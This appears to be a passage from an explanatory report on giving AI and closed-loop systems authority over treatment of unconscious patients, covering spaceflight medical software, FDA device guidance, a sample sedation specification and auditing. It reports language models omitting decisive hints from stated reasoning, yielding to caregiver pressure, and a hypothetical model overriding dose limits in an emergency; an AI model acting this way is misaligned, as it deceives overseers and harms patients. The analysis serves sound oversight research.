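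Keeping a mouse in torpor for a day is very far from keeping a person in it for six months. In 2023, researchers working with ESA expressed hope that human trials might be possible in about a decade. Cypko and colleagues still call torpor "visionary" and mention it only for missions beyond Mars, where a system might have to control the sleeping crew's vital functions without human oversight.

An astronaut could consent to torpor in advance and specify when the system must wake her. But because she would be healthy when it began, the system's risks would have to compare well with those of spending the journey awake. That is a much harder standard to meet than improving the odds of someone who is already dying. At least one person should stay awake, because a sleeper who needs days to recover cannot respond to an alarm.

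### Software that advises the crew

NASA and Google are developing the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA). *Doc-in-a Box* (Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a group of language-model programs with separate roles, such as nurse, laboratory technician and imaging specialist, and a program that coordinates them. *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025) explains that the tool supports a medical officer or flight surgeon, who makes the decisions.

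Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision*, tested an early version with the kind of practical exam that medical students take. A volunteer played the medical officer, and three physicians scored the software on three cases. It earned 88% of the available marks for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain. These percentages do not measure how often it would diagnose patients correctly. According to the abstract, the software did better on diagnosis than on treatment and had some trouble with complex cases.

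None of the three patients was unconscious or close to death, so the test has little bearing on the emergencies that matter most here. The software ran on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that is now far behind the best. A current model would probably score higher, but the spacecraft has to carry the computer that runs it, which limits the model's size. Garcia and colleagues had already moved to a smaller model for this reason, and they would need to repeat the test with whatever version flies.

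CMO-DA has not yet gone to space. Le (2026), in *NASA Human Research Program’s Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration*, still calls it a proof of concept, though the team has connected it to a portable ultrasound scanner in a simulated mission. The software company Red Hat reports that researchers are testing an offline version on a ground-based twin of a computer aboard the space station. Ejenta's *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations* describes one part of the system that can guide an untrained person through a kidney ultrasound, which would be most valuable when the medical officer is the patient.

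The Canadian Space Agency's counterpart is the Connected Care Medical Module, or C2M2. Mani and colleagues divide its software into three classes. The first follows fixed rules, the second estimates which diagnoses are likely, and the third would keep learning during the mission. Current prototypes have reached the second class, and teams are testing them in remote Indigenous communities in northern Canada.

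Mani and colleagues illustrate C2M2 with an invented emergency on Mars. The medical officer collapses, and a geologist with basic medical training asks the system for help. It reads the officer's vital signs, shows the geologist how to open the airway, and calculates a dose of intravenous fluid. The officer wakes within 15 minutes. The scenario shows how the designers hope C2M2 will work, but it is not evidence that the system would save anyone.

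In that story, the geologist gives every treatment, so the software only advises. The plans for Mars include "closed-loop therapeutic feedback", which would presumably give the system dose authority by letting it adjust some treatments itself. A system that chose the sedative and started it without asking anyone would have treatment authority, and neither project has shown that its software is ready for that.

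Someone must also notice when the person in charge becomes incapacitated. Wojdecka, Balint and Platt (2025), in *Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight*, argue that an onboard system should recognize when an astronaut is too hypoxic, tired or hurt to perform a task. They interviewed 25 experts and used role-play, based on a mission in which only one of four astronauts lands on Mars. If that person collapses, nobody is there to follow the software's advice. A lone astronaut therefore has more reason to let a machine act than one with crewmates nearby, and should decide before landing what it may do.

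### Who is in charge

NASA's *3.0 Health and Medical Care* (2025), part of the agency's health standard for spaceflight, puts medical care under a team that includes the flight surgeon and the crew medical officer. Mani and colleagues expect flight surgeons to become advisers in emergencies far from Earth. Garcia and colleagues' scale of autonomy has the medical officer decide alone during a communications blackout and take responsibility for the result, which works only while the officer is conscious.

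A mission therefore needs a line of succession, and the Institute of Medicine called for a chain of command in medical emergencies. A sensible division would be as follows:

- The patient decides what treatment is for, through instructions she gave before launch.
- The medical officer, or a named deputy, chooses treatments.
- The flight surgeon advises when there is time, and can overrule the deputy on medical questions that can wait.
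- The commander protects the rest of the crew and controls supplies that everyone may need.
- The agency sets the rules before launch but does not decide individual cases during a blackout.

The software should not have decision authority, even when everyone in this line of authority is unconscious or out of contact. The deputy can use it to check who is in charge and what the patient wrote.

The patient's proxy also needs a stand-in. Her husband on Earth could answer most questions about her goals within an hour, but not during a communications blackout. A crewmate could act for him then, although the crewmate may later need the same drugs. The astronaut should name both people in advance and tell them how far they may depart from her instructions.

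Astronauts may consent before flight to automated treatment they would otherwise refuse, because the agency asking for their consent also chooses who flies. Doctors who have no part in crew selection should record each astronaut's wishes about this treatment, and the agency should let astronauts change them in private during the mission.

### Stopping treatment and death aboard

Before launch, NASA requires every human spaceflight program to have criteria for ending medical care. The standard lists three reasons a crew might stop: treatment is futile, supplies have run out, or continuing would use up what the rest of the crew needs to survive. When survival is impossible, the crew must still be able to provide comfort care, including pain relief and sedation.

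The Institute of Medicine also wanted guidelines but warned against restrictive ones. It cited doctors in Antarctica who successfully treated bleeding around a patient's brain by improvising with poor equipment. Under a strict rule, they might have had to give up. The two positions are compatible if the criteria set out when the crew should stop and think, and people still make the decision. A rule requiring a ventilator to be switched off after a fixed number of days would be much harder to defend.

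NASA's *Mortality Related to Human Spaceflight* (2023) says programs should decide in advance who may pronounce a crew member dead and who completes the death certificate. A monitor should not pronounce death on its own, since a loose sensor can look like a stopped heart. The crew may also have to collect evidence, and Scientific American reports that NASA trains astronauts to do so. Some samples must go into cold storage within 12 hours. US law requires astronauts to state how they want the agency to handle their remains. NASA's rule on ending care calls for the program to set criteria but does not mention a directive from each astronaut. Astronauts should have at least as much say over their treatment as they have over their remains.

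### When the medical officer is the patient

Suppose a gas cylinder breaks loose in a habitat on Mars and hits the medical officer on the head. She has a seizure, loses consciousness and starts to breathe poorly. Messages to and from Earth take 20 minutes each way. The three other people in the habitat include a deputy with paramedic training, and they have 10,000 milligrams of propofol. Treating her for the next 60 hours would take 140 milligrams an hour, or 8,400 milligrams. These numbers are invented but realistic.

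The deputy cannot wait. With the software's guidance, the deputy opens her airway, gives oxygen, inserts a laryngeal mask, and starts the sedative within limits the flight surgeon approved before launch. Five minutes after the accident, a crewmate sends her readings to Earth, where they arrive at minute 25. If the doctors there need ten minutes to agree, their answer arrives at minute 55, based on readings that are by then 50 minutes old. A single instruction could be out of date, so they should send instructions for several possible changes, such as one pupil becoming larger than the other.

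Even an hour's wait for this answer uses only 140 milligrams of the sedative, or 1.4% of the supply. The crew can therefore start treatment at once and leave the decision about using most of the stock until later.

How much should they keep back? One reason for a reserve is that another crew member may need it. If 400 days of the mission remain, Cheung and colleagues' figure implies a risk of only about 0.5% that one of the other three will need general anesthesia:

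2.56% × (3/6) × (400/950) ≈ 0.54%

If continued sedation with propofol raised the medical officer's chance of survival by even 10 percentage points, saving the drug for a crewmate would be a poor choice. The crew might also want it for lesser problems, such as setting a broken bone, but that would not change the conclusion much. The case for saving a supply is stronger when everyone will certainly need it, as with oxygen.

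The better reason to keep a reserve of sedative is that the patient may need it to die without distress if treatment fails. Suppose the rules hold back 3,000 milligrams of propofol for comfort care and other emergencies. The remaining 7,000 would last 50 hours, long enough to exchange dozens of messages with Earth. An automatic controller might extend that to 100 hours, since one used about half as much propofol as manual dosing in intensive care patients on Earth, but nobody has tested this in space.

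| Decision | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Open the airway, give oxygen, start the sedative | At once | Deputy, with advice from the software |
| Adjust the dose within set limits | Every few minutes | Deputy, or a controller the deputy is supervising |
| Replace the mask with a breathing tube, if she is stable | Can wait 40 minutes or more | Flight surgeon advises, deputy decides |
| Use the reserve to keep treating her | Within 50 hours | Commander, after hearing from the flight surgeon and her proxy |
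| End life support | When the criteria call for a review | Her directive or proxy, with the flight surgeon's forecast |
| Who replaces her, how large the reserve is, what she would refuse, who can pronounce death | Before launch | Astronaut, crew and agency, each for their own part |

The fifty hours will also exhaust the crew. The deputy has to sleep, and the other two have little medical training and a habitat to run. An alarm and a controller that holds the dose overnight would help, provided someone awake knows how to support her breathing if it fails.

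A two-week blackout would change the third, fourth and fifth rows. The deputy would have to decide about the tube alone, and the crewmate the patient had named would speak for her instead of her husband. If the patient had written in her directive that she would accept any treatment that gave her a reasonable chance of waking up, the three of them would have to judge what counts as reasonable, using a forecast from software that has no data on head injuries on Mars.

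## How can the machine's authority be written down as a specification?

Engineers already write down most of a machine's authority when the machine only adjusts a dose. They state which variable it controls, how much drug it may give and what it does when something fails. It is harder to specify what happens when nobody answers an alarm, or how a machine should handle decisions that depend on a patient's values.

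### What engineers specify now

The main American guide is the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers automatic anesthesia machines, ventilators and blood pressure systems, among others. Its recommendations are not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. For a pump holding the woman's BIS at 50 during her operation, the specification would include:

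- Entrance criteria: the information the pump needs before automatic control can start, such as her weight, a clear brain-wave signal and the anesthesiologist's target.
- Exit criteria: the information staff receive when automatic control ends, such as her condition and how much drug she has had.
- Limits on the drug: the highest and lowest rates, the total over time, and how fast the rate may change. The total should include drug that her body has not yet responded to.
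- Fallback mode: the state the pump enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to state whether the device determines the therapeutic objective, for example by choosing the target level. This distinguishes treatment authority from dose authority. A pump with a hidden rule that lets the BIS rise to 60 when blood pressure falls has treatment authority, and its manufacturer should disclose the rule to both the regulator and the anesthesiologist.

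The FDA's guidance relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard that sets requirements for analysing, designing and testing these controllers. The current edition, IEC (2020), applies to adaptive controllers and neural networks as well as simpler designs. The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, but it advises manufacturers to discuss learned algorithms with the agency and to describe the model, its training and how well the patients in the data represent those it will treat. It does not specify how much evidence a learned dosing rule needs.

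A device can also hide a problem while staying within all its limits. Suppose the woman is bleeding internally while an automatic system controls her norepinephrine. The system keeps raising the dose, her blood pressure stays at 70 mmHg, and the low-pressure alarm never sounds. Without the device, her pressure would have fallen and the alarm would have brought a nurse. The FDA warns about this effect and recommends showing staff the past and present dose, with alarms where necessary. A specification should therefore limit the trend in the dose as well as the dose itself.

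### When a sensor fails

Fallback is the hardest clause to write for an unconscious patient because switching the device off may not be safe.

| Treatment | If the device stops | If it keeps its last setting | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol during surgery | She may wake within minutes | The setting may be based on false readings | The usual rate from before the fault |
| Ventilator | She may suffocate | The breaths may stop suiting her lungs | Fixed breaths with a pressure limit |
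| Norepinephrine | Her blood pressure may collapse | Her blood pressure may climb too high | The last reliable rate, with frequent cuff readings |

An example with invented numbers shows how to choose a fallback. The woman is resistant to propofol and needs 4.3 µg/mL in her brain for a BIS of 50. The pump has been giving her a steady 440 milligrams an hour. A sensor on her forehead then comes loose, and for two minutes electrical noise produces a false BIS of 80. The controller doubles the rate to 880 before the software recognizes the fault.

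If the pump stops and the concentration in her brain halves every ten minutes, her true BIS will pass 60 after about three minutes and reach 68 after six. If the pump instead freezes at its last rate, the concentration will eventually double, which would take her BIS to about 20 and could cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The FDA gives the example of a device that loses its sensor and continues treatment at a predetermined level. Here, a sensible level is the 440 milligrams an hour from before the readings went wrong. The full fallback could work like this:

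1. The pump returns to 440 milligrams an hour and sounds an alarm, both in the room and on the anesthesiologist's phone.
2. The screen shows the cause, the last reliable BIS and the drug given since, including about 15 extra milligrams from the two bad minutes.
3. If a separate sensor shows her blood pressure falling below a set limit, the pump lowers the rate by a fixed step.
4. Once someone has reattached the sensor, the pump asks what drugs staff gave by hand before it resumes automatic control.

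This state is safe only for a while. A new incision could make 440 milligrams an hour too little, and in a long operation the same rate will slowly become too much. The third step also raises the risk of waking to reduce the risk of low blood pressure. The anesthesiologist should approve that choice before the operation, or the device will make a treatment decision just when it has lost its main source of information.

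All of this assumes that someone will come to the bedside, but an intensive care nurse may be busy with another patient. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how long staff need to react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. If safety depends on a person stepping in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this works. A simulator test with an attentive nurse is weak evidence that it would work on a short-staffed ward at night.

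### What scales of autonomy leave out

Engineers often describe a machine's independence with a scale. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) uses one with six levels, which correspond only roughly to the three kinds of authority.

| Level | What the robot does | Closest kind of authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the user's commands | None |
| 1 | Assists while a human has continuous control | None |
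| 2 | Performs a specific task that a human started | Dose |
| 3 | Proposes strategies for a human to choose or approve | Dose, with advice on treatment |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | Treatment |
| 5 | Performs a whole procedure without a human | Treatment |

The scale measures how much a human is involved, not what is at stake in the decision. An implanted defibrillator is at about level 2, although it can shock a dying patient years after a doctor last thought about it. A preference predictor takes no action, yet it may determine whether the patient lives. A level 5 robot that removed the woman's tumor would have no goal authority if she had agreed to the operation and its purpose.

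Goldman (2023), in *Remote Control of Medical Devices*, points out that people often use "autonomous" and "automated" interchangeably. Another approach is to sort machines by the kind of work they do. Zaouter (2020), in *Autonomous Systems in Anesthesia*, describes three types of anesthesia robot, including those that deliver drugs and "cognitive" ones that support decisions. This is closer to a division by authority, but the decision-support type could include both a robot that advises on a dose and one that advises on ending treatment.

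Scales are still useful to regulators. Yang and colleagues argue that a robot at level 5, and possibly level 4, is practicing medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. They suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed the robot, as it does human surgeons. Licensing would test the robot's skill, but a specification would still have to state who chose the goal and what happens if the supervising doctor cannot be reached.

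### Limits and rewards

For a system that learns or plans, engineers can write a safety rule as a hard constraint or as part of the objective. A hard constraint removes an option before the system compares the rest. A penalty leaves the option available at a price:

- Constraint: choose the action *a* with the highest reward R(a) among the permitted actions.
- Penalty: choose the action with the highest R(a) − λ·v(a), where v(a) is the size of the violation and λ is its price.

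Suppose an extra dose of propofol would earn 60 points for better control of the BIS but lose 50 for pushing the woman's blood pressure below its limit. The system would give the dose because it gains 10 points overall. Raising the penalty to 500 would prevent this, but the system would still give a dose expected to earn 600. The sepsis program that could offset a death with enough small dose reductions had the same weakness.

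Constraints can also fail because an engineer sets a limit too low, as with the propofol cap that anesthesiologists sometimes had to override in Joosten and colleagues' trial. Two constraints can conflict. If the woman cannot have both a BIS below 60 and a mean blood pressure above 65, no permitted action remains, so the engineer must specify which limit takes priority. A constraint also works only on something the machine can detect. The machine can easily enforce "never exceed 150 milligrams an hour," but it cannot enforce "never treat her against her wishes" until someone establishes what her wishes are.

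A hospital can state its priorities to a language model in ordinary words. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, found that capable models all ranked patients well by urgency. Unsafe behavior came largely from how a system turned that ranking into a decision when nobody had told it how to weigh different errors. When models were given such instructions, they followed them consistently. A hospital should therefore specify how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to raise a false alarm (ten times as bad, for example), because a model without that instruction will still apply some ratio.

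### Principles written for a general-purpose model

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith mostly favor good judgment over strict rules because rules cannot anticipate every situation. They think rules make more sense when errors are so serious that people need to predict and check what the model will do. By that test, a bedside specification should consist mostly of rules.

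The document gives higher priority to not undermining human oversight than to the model's other values. Its stated reason is that training is imperfect, and a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone knowing. Under this rule, the model should not resist when people with proper authority tell it to stop, though it does not have to obey every user. A sedation system needs the same rule, plus a requirement that stopping must put the patient in a safe state.

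The document's account of whose instructions count fits an unconscious patient less well. The model acts for its "principals", mainly Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and their users. It should also care about other people's interests, but it doesn't take instructions from them. In a hospital, the users would be doctors and nurses, and the woman would be one of the other people. Medicine gives her more say, because a valid refusal she signed last year can override what her doctor wants today. The document tells the model to respect users' choices about their own lives, but her husband would be making a choice about hers. A hospital would have to add its own rules for earlier refusals and for relatives' decisions.

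The document also lists seven things the model must never do, whatever the other considerations, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. None of them concerns ending an individual patient's treatment. Askell and Carlsmith also write that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, which is even more obvious when the decision concerns a ventilator. They wrote the document for general-access models, and acknowledge that some specialized models do not fully fit it and that a model's behavior may depart from it. A hospital could draw useful ideas from it for a medical specification, but could not use it as the specification itself.

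### Matching the medic

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has tried to specify values by copying them from individual experts. Its In the Moment program studies decisions on which experts disagree. DARPA (2023) planned to begin with triage in small military units and then move to mass casualties. Kitware, one of the program's contractors, reports in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that the second phase dealt with cybersecurity instead.

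*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of such a specification. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios in which each answer showed a high or low level of an attribute, such as fairness, risk aversion or a tendency to follow protocol. The researchers described the desired level in a model's instructions and sampled five answers. They then sampled five more with the opposite instructions and counted each of these against the option it chose. With this method, one version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, matched the desired level 83% of the time for high levels and 86% for low ones, compared with about half without it. Another model, Falcon, barely improved.

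These results show that a model can apply whatever attitude is described to it. In *ALIGN* (2025), a model set to give "moral desert" a high weight first treated a person who had tried to stop a thief, and then treated the thief.

The program measures success by trust, which Turek (2024) defines in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested this with 64 military medical staff. Participants trusted a decision-maker more if its choices resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between an AI matched to them and an unmatched one, they picked the matched one 85% of the time, but this does not show how often they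 would have chosen an AI over a human.

British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025. They learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had reviewed was an AI, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. This kept their attitudes to AI from affecting their answers, but it also meant the trials could not measure how willing they were to delegate to something they knew was a machine.

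People may also be willing to delegate decisions without having good reason to. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann (2026) finds that delegating one kind of decision can be rational even if the machine's values differ significantly from the person's, because the machine may be more accurate or have better options. Delegating every decision would require almost perfect agreement on values. This supports giving a machine narrow authority and suggests that a medic could reasonably use a very accurate system that does not share the medic's values.

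The deeper problem for unconscious patients is that the attributes are the medic's. Those tested included how much a medic favors patients from the medic's own unit and how much weight the medic gives to a patient's blame for the situation. A wounded prisoner has no reason to accept either as a basis for treatment. The First Geneva Convention forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality and allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first. A specification for real triage would have to exclude some values even if the most trusted medic held them. The method could do more for patients if it matched a system to their own priorities, and McVay and colleagues list support for patient advocates as a possible future use.

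### A sample specification

The following specification is for an AI system that controls the woman's propofol in intensive care, four days after her cardiac arrest, and can search her records. The numbers are invented, and her doctors would have to set the real ones.

1. Start. Automatic control begins only when the sensors work and the responsible doctor has entered a sedation target, dose limits, the time of the next review and two people to call.
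2. Permitted actions. The system may give 40 to 150 milligrams of propofol an hour and change the rate by up to 20 every ten minutes. Its purpose is to keep her drowsy but able to open her eyes when someone speaks. It lowers the dose, within these limits, if her mean blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg.
3. Order of instructions. A clinician caring for her can take over at any time. Otherwise the system obeys clause 6 first, then any refusal in her directive that the doctor has confirmed applies, then the doctor's orders, then the nurse's orders within them. It passes on to the doctor anything her husband says about her wishes. It treats text in her records as information, never as an order.
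4. Calling a human. The system calls the nurse at once if a sensor fails, the dose stays at a limit for ten minutes or rises by half within an hour, two orders conflict, a review is due, or it finds new evidence of her wishes. It also calls if she moves unexpectedly or if anything happens that these clauses do not cover. After a movement, it does not raise the dose until someone has checked whether she is in pain or trying to communicate.
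5. No answer. The alarm goes to the second person after one minute and the emergency team after three. Until someone comes, the system keeps the last reliable dose, lowering it only for low blood pressure, and her life support continues. Silence never gives the system new powers.
6. Never alone. The system may not change its target or limits, start or stop another drug, or end or withhold life support. It may not decide whether her directive applies, act on a prediction of what she would want, silence an alarm or edit these clauses.

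Some of these choices have drawbacks. Under clause 4, she might pull out her breathing tube before the nurse arrives, so a doctor could reasonably allow one small dose increase first. Clause 6 outranks her directive, so if she had refused ventilation beyond seven days and the seventh day ended at midnight, the machine would keep treating her until a doctor acted. The doctor should schedule the review before that deadline.

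This division of labor resembles a design in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, in which software passes morally important decisions to people and handles the rest. People can change the allocation at any time. That design depends on the software recognizing which decisions are morally important. Most of the triggers in clause 4 are more reliable because a sensor or a clock can detect them, but recognizing "new evidence of her wishes" still requires the system to understand what it reads.

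### A seizure at three in the morning

Suppose the specification's author never thought about seizures, which are common after a cardiac arrest. At 3 a.m., the woman's brain-wave recording shows what looks like a seizure. She is on 80 milligrams of propofol an hour. The nurse and the second person on the list are both busy with another patient's cardiac arrest, and the emergency team will arrive seven minutes after the system calls it.

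The last trigger in clause 4 works, because the system calls for help about an event that no clause covers. But clause 5 brings that help too slowly. The alarm reaches the emergency team after three minutes, so nobody arrives until minute ten, although doctors treat a seizure that lasts five minutes as an emergency. Propofol can stop seizures, and the doctor has already approved up to 150 milligrams an hour. But the system may change the dose only to keep her drowsy, so raising it to stop a seizure would mean choosing a new treatment. Even if a loose interpretation of the system's purpose allowed the increase, the dose would take half an hour to reach 150 because of the limit on changes.

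A model trained to rely on judgment might break the limit and raise the dose. There is a case for doing so, because the doctor has approved that amount of drug and the system could lower the dose later. However, a loose sensor or jerking muscles can produce a signal that looks like a seizure. More propofol would lower the patient's blood pressure, and it might stop the visible jerks while the seizure continued in her brain. If the system may set aside its limits whenever it classifies a situation as an emergency, the limits won't constrain it when they are needed.

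The author can fix most of this without giving the machine more authority, by having it call the emergency team immediately for a suspected seizure. That brings help at minute seven. To allow treatment sooner, the doctor could write a standing order for this patient: if the seizure lasts five minutes and her blood pressure is high enough, raise the dose straight to 150. The doctor would then have chosen the treatment in advance, and the machine would only carry it out. Neither change covers events that nobody anticipated, so a ward that cannot reliably send someone within a few minutes should not leave her alone with the system.

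## How can its decisions be tested and audited when the patient cannot report harm?

An unconscious patient cannot tell anyone that a dose was too small or a treatment unwanted, so testers and auditors have to look for harm themselves. If a system adjusts doses, they can test it on simulated patients before it reaches a ward and audit it afterwards using detailed logs and independent measurements. A system that interprets a patient's wishes is much harder to test because often nobody knows the right answer.

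### From simulated patients to the ward

To show that the woman's sedation system meets its specification, its manufacturer would normally start with tests that cannot hurt anyone.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | Bad doses across thousands of bodies and faults | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Real device, simulated patient | Slow pumps, delays, lost connections | Unexpected reactions of a living body |
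| Animals | Side effects in a whole body | Differences from humans, rare harms |
| Silent running beside clinicians | Missing data, strange recommendations | The effects of the system's own doses |
| Supervised use | Effects on patients and staff | Rare harms, and results with less supervision |
| Surveillance after sale | Rare harms, effects of updates | Harms that nobody looks for |

The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices covers the first three stages in detail. It notes that the patient model used to test a controller will generally differ from the one engineers used to design it. If the design model leaves out propofol's effect on blood pressure, a test on the same model will miss that effect.

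In the second stage, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real pump runs and an instrument sends its measured output to a simulated patient. A signal generator then turns the simulated response into brain waves for the real sensor. This equipment can add delays, so the FDA asks manufacturers to measure them. Animal studies should address questions that the other methods cannot answer. But if 20 animals come through unharmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 14%, even if animals responded exactly as people do.

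Silent running is a better test of software that gives occasional advice than of a controller. Suppose the system would have given the woman 100 milligrams of propofol an hour, but her nurse gave 80. Ten minutes later she is more awake than she would have been on the system's dose, so the system recommends still more. Its recommendations can look dangerous even though it might have settled at 100 if it had been in control.

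Supervised use tests the staff as well as the machine. The FDA warns that the errors people make with automation can't always be predicted before real use, and it recommends recording how people respond to faults. But if 300 patients complete supervised use without serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without serious harm, so some harms will appear only after the machine is on sale.

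Surveillance usually depends on someone reporting a problem, but nobody may notice when a patient who cannot communicate is in pain. Hospitals should therefore also review a random sample of cases in which nothing seemed to go wrong. Many systems never reach this stage. A 2020 review of 172 articles on AI in critical care, cited in ICU Management & Practice (2025), found that only 1% of the articles attempted real-time testing.

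### What the record must contain

The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log the system's variables and settings, every mode change, the number of automatic adjustments and clinician interventions, and anything staff enter, so that investigators can find the root cause of a failure. For devices connected to one another around a patient, the FDA refers to a separate standard on forensic data logging, ANSI/AAMI 2700-2-1.

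A system that can also search the woman's records needs a fuller log. This invented entry follows the sample specification for her propofol.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Day 5, 02:14:20 |
| Version | Software 4.2, limits approved by the responsible doctor at 18:05 |
| Measurements | BIS 71, poor signal, high muscle activity, mean blood pressure 78, arm movement |
| Target | Drowsy, opens eyes to voice; unchanged since 18:05 |
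| Dose | 80 mg/h before and after; 179 mg since midnight |
| Mode | Automatic control changed to hold |
| Rule | Clause 4: no increase after a movement until someone checks her |
| Calls | Nurse at 02:14:21, no answer; second person at 02:15:21, arrived 02:17:05 |
| Human action | She nodded when asked about pain; pain relief at 02:19; automatic control resumed at 02:24 |
| Directive | Version signed March 3, checked by the doctor on day 4; no clause applied |
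| Reason shown to staff | "Movement. Possible pain or light sedation." |

An auditor who has the readings from before and after this entry could rerun the same version of the software and check that it holds the dose. For a language model, the log must also include the exact instructions, the passages the model retrieved and the settings that control randomness. All the clocks must also agree. If the pump's clock is three minutes fast, a dose that caused a fall in blood pressure may appear to have been given after the fall.

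If a patient's advance directive and the family disagree, the log should show who said what and who settled the disagreement. *When advance directives clash with family consent* argues for a protocol for such disagreements in China and South Korea, with auditable steps and a route for escalation.

Even a log of everything a system detected will omit the events it missed. If the system mistakes a seizure for electrical noise, the log will not show the seizure, so an auditor also needs the original brain-wave recording.

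### Why a stated reason is not enough

The last line of the log is the least reliable if a language model wrote it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both are older models, but the result shows that plausible reasoning can omit what decided the answer.

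A model can also produce convincing reasons for opposite answers. *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* describes a question about a patient without an advance directive. GPT-4o moved between three options and needed seven trials to reach a majority answer. In one trial it recommended advising the family against aggressive care, and in another it explained why that advice would be wrong.

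Explanations may also hide how fixed a decision is. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models ten times on each of 50 clinical dilemmas. The explanations usually discussed values on both sides, as if the choice were close, but the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases.

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing one input and running the model again. Suppose the model recommends continuing an unconscious woman's ventilation "because her directive does not apply". If it recommends stopping once the auditor removes her husband's messages, those messages influenced the recommendation even though the explanation didn't mention them. The auditor should run both versions several times to check that the difference isn't random.

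### Measures beyond survival

A hospital could track the following alongside deaths:

- Time over- or under-sedated: the share of time the patient is deeper or lighter than her doctor intended. A nurse should check this by speaking to her, because the device's own sensor cannot reveal its own errors.
- Overrides: how often staff reject or change what the system does. A low rate may mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking it.
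- Missed escalations: the share of events that should have brought a human but did not. Reviewers have to find these events in other records.
- Goal-concordant care: whether the treatment matched what the patient wanted.
- Differences between groups: whether any of these results are worse for some patients, such as those of one ethnic group or those without relatives.

A system's log can show that it met every target even when one group of patients fared worse than another. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared finger-clip oxygen readings with blood tests. When the clip showed 92 to 96%, the blood test showed oxygen below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients. An automatic ventilator using the clip to aim for 92 to 96% could therefore meet its target in both groups while leaving more Black patients short of oxygen.

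Equal error rates across patient groups may not be enough to make a model fair. A model could be wrong about the wishes of 20% of patients in each of two groups, but its errors could all be withholding wanted treatment in one group and giving unwanted treatment in the other. Ahmad argues that fairness at the end of life also requires faithfully representing each patient's worldview and values.

Goal-concordant care is the most important of these measures for life support, and the hardest to calculate. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments in advance decisions* calls this care essential to quality but especially difficult to deliver when consciousness is impaired. It is hard to measure for the same reason. Suppose a hospital treats 200 unconscious patients, and only 60 had recorded a clear wish. If 48 of those 60 received care that matched their wishes, the hospital could report a rate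 of 80%. But nobody knows whether the other 140 did, so the rate for all 200 could be from 24% to 94%.

Relatives can provide some of the missing evidence afterwards, but they are often unsure what the patient wanted, and a husband who agreed to stop treatment has a motive to believe that his wife would have agreed too. Patients who recover can speak for themselves, but recovery may have changed their views, and their answers cannot be compared with those of patients who died. Hospitals should report how often care matched patients' known wishes, along with the share of patients whose wishes were unknown. The reviewers who judge whether care matched a patient's wishes should not know whether the patient survived or what the AI recommended.

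### How language models handle ethics cases

Tests on written cases are the main evidence of how language models would handle a patient's wishes. Models are fairly consistent when researchers reword a case. Chandak and colleagues tested three models and found that fewer than 9% of answers changed when they reworded the sentences about the patient's values, compared with 3% when they repeated the original. When they reversed the meaning of those sentences, 23% of answers changed. A change in the patient's values should not always change the recommendation, but this result leaves some doubt about how much weight the models gave those values.

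Even when the researchers removed the instruction to choose, the models also recommended an option in about 99% of responses. The researchers had written the cases to make deferral difficult, but a bedside system needs to pass such decisions to a doctor, and this test gives little reason to expect it to do so unprompted.

A model can also answer consistently and still judge badly. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models 60 yes-or-no questions three times each. Llama-3-8B, a small model, never changed an answer. It approved the proposed action only 17% of the time, while the other four models approved it 39 to 44% of the time. Pairs of models agreed on 79% of the cases. The study did not define correct answers, so it cannot show which model was right.

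Pressure from a family is a more serious problem. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 450 cases involving older adults, children and animals. A simulated caregiver pressed for a worse treatment for up to five turns. Among cases a model had answered appropriately when asked neutrally, this pressure raised the share ending in inappropriate advice by 10 to 51 percentage points, compared with a neutral conversation of the same length.

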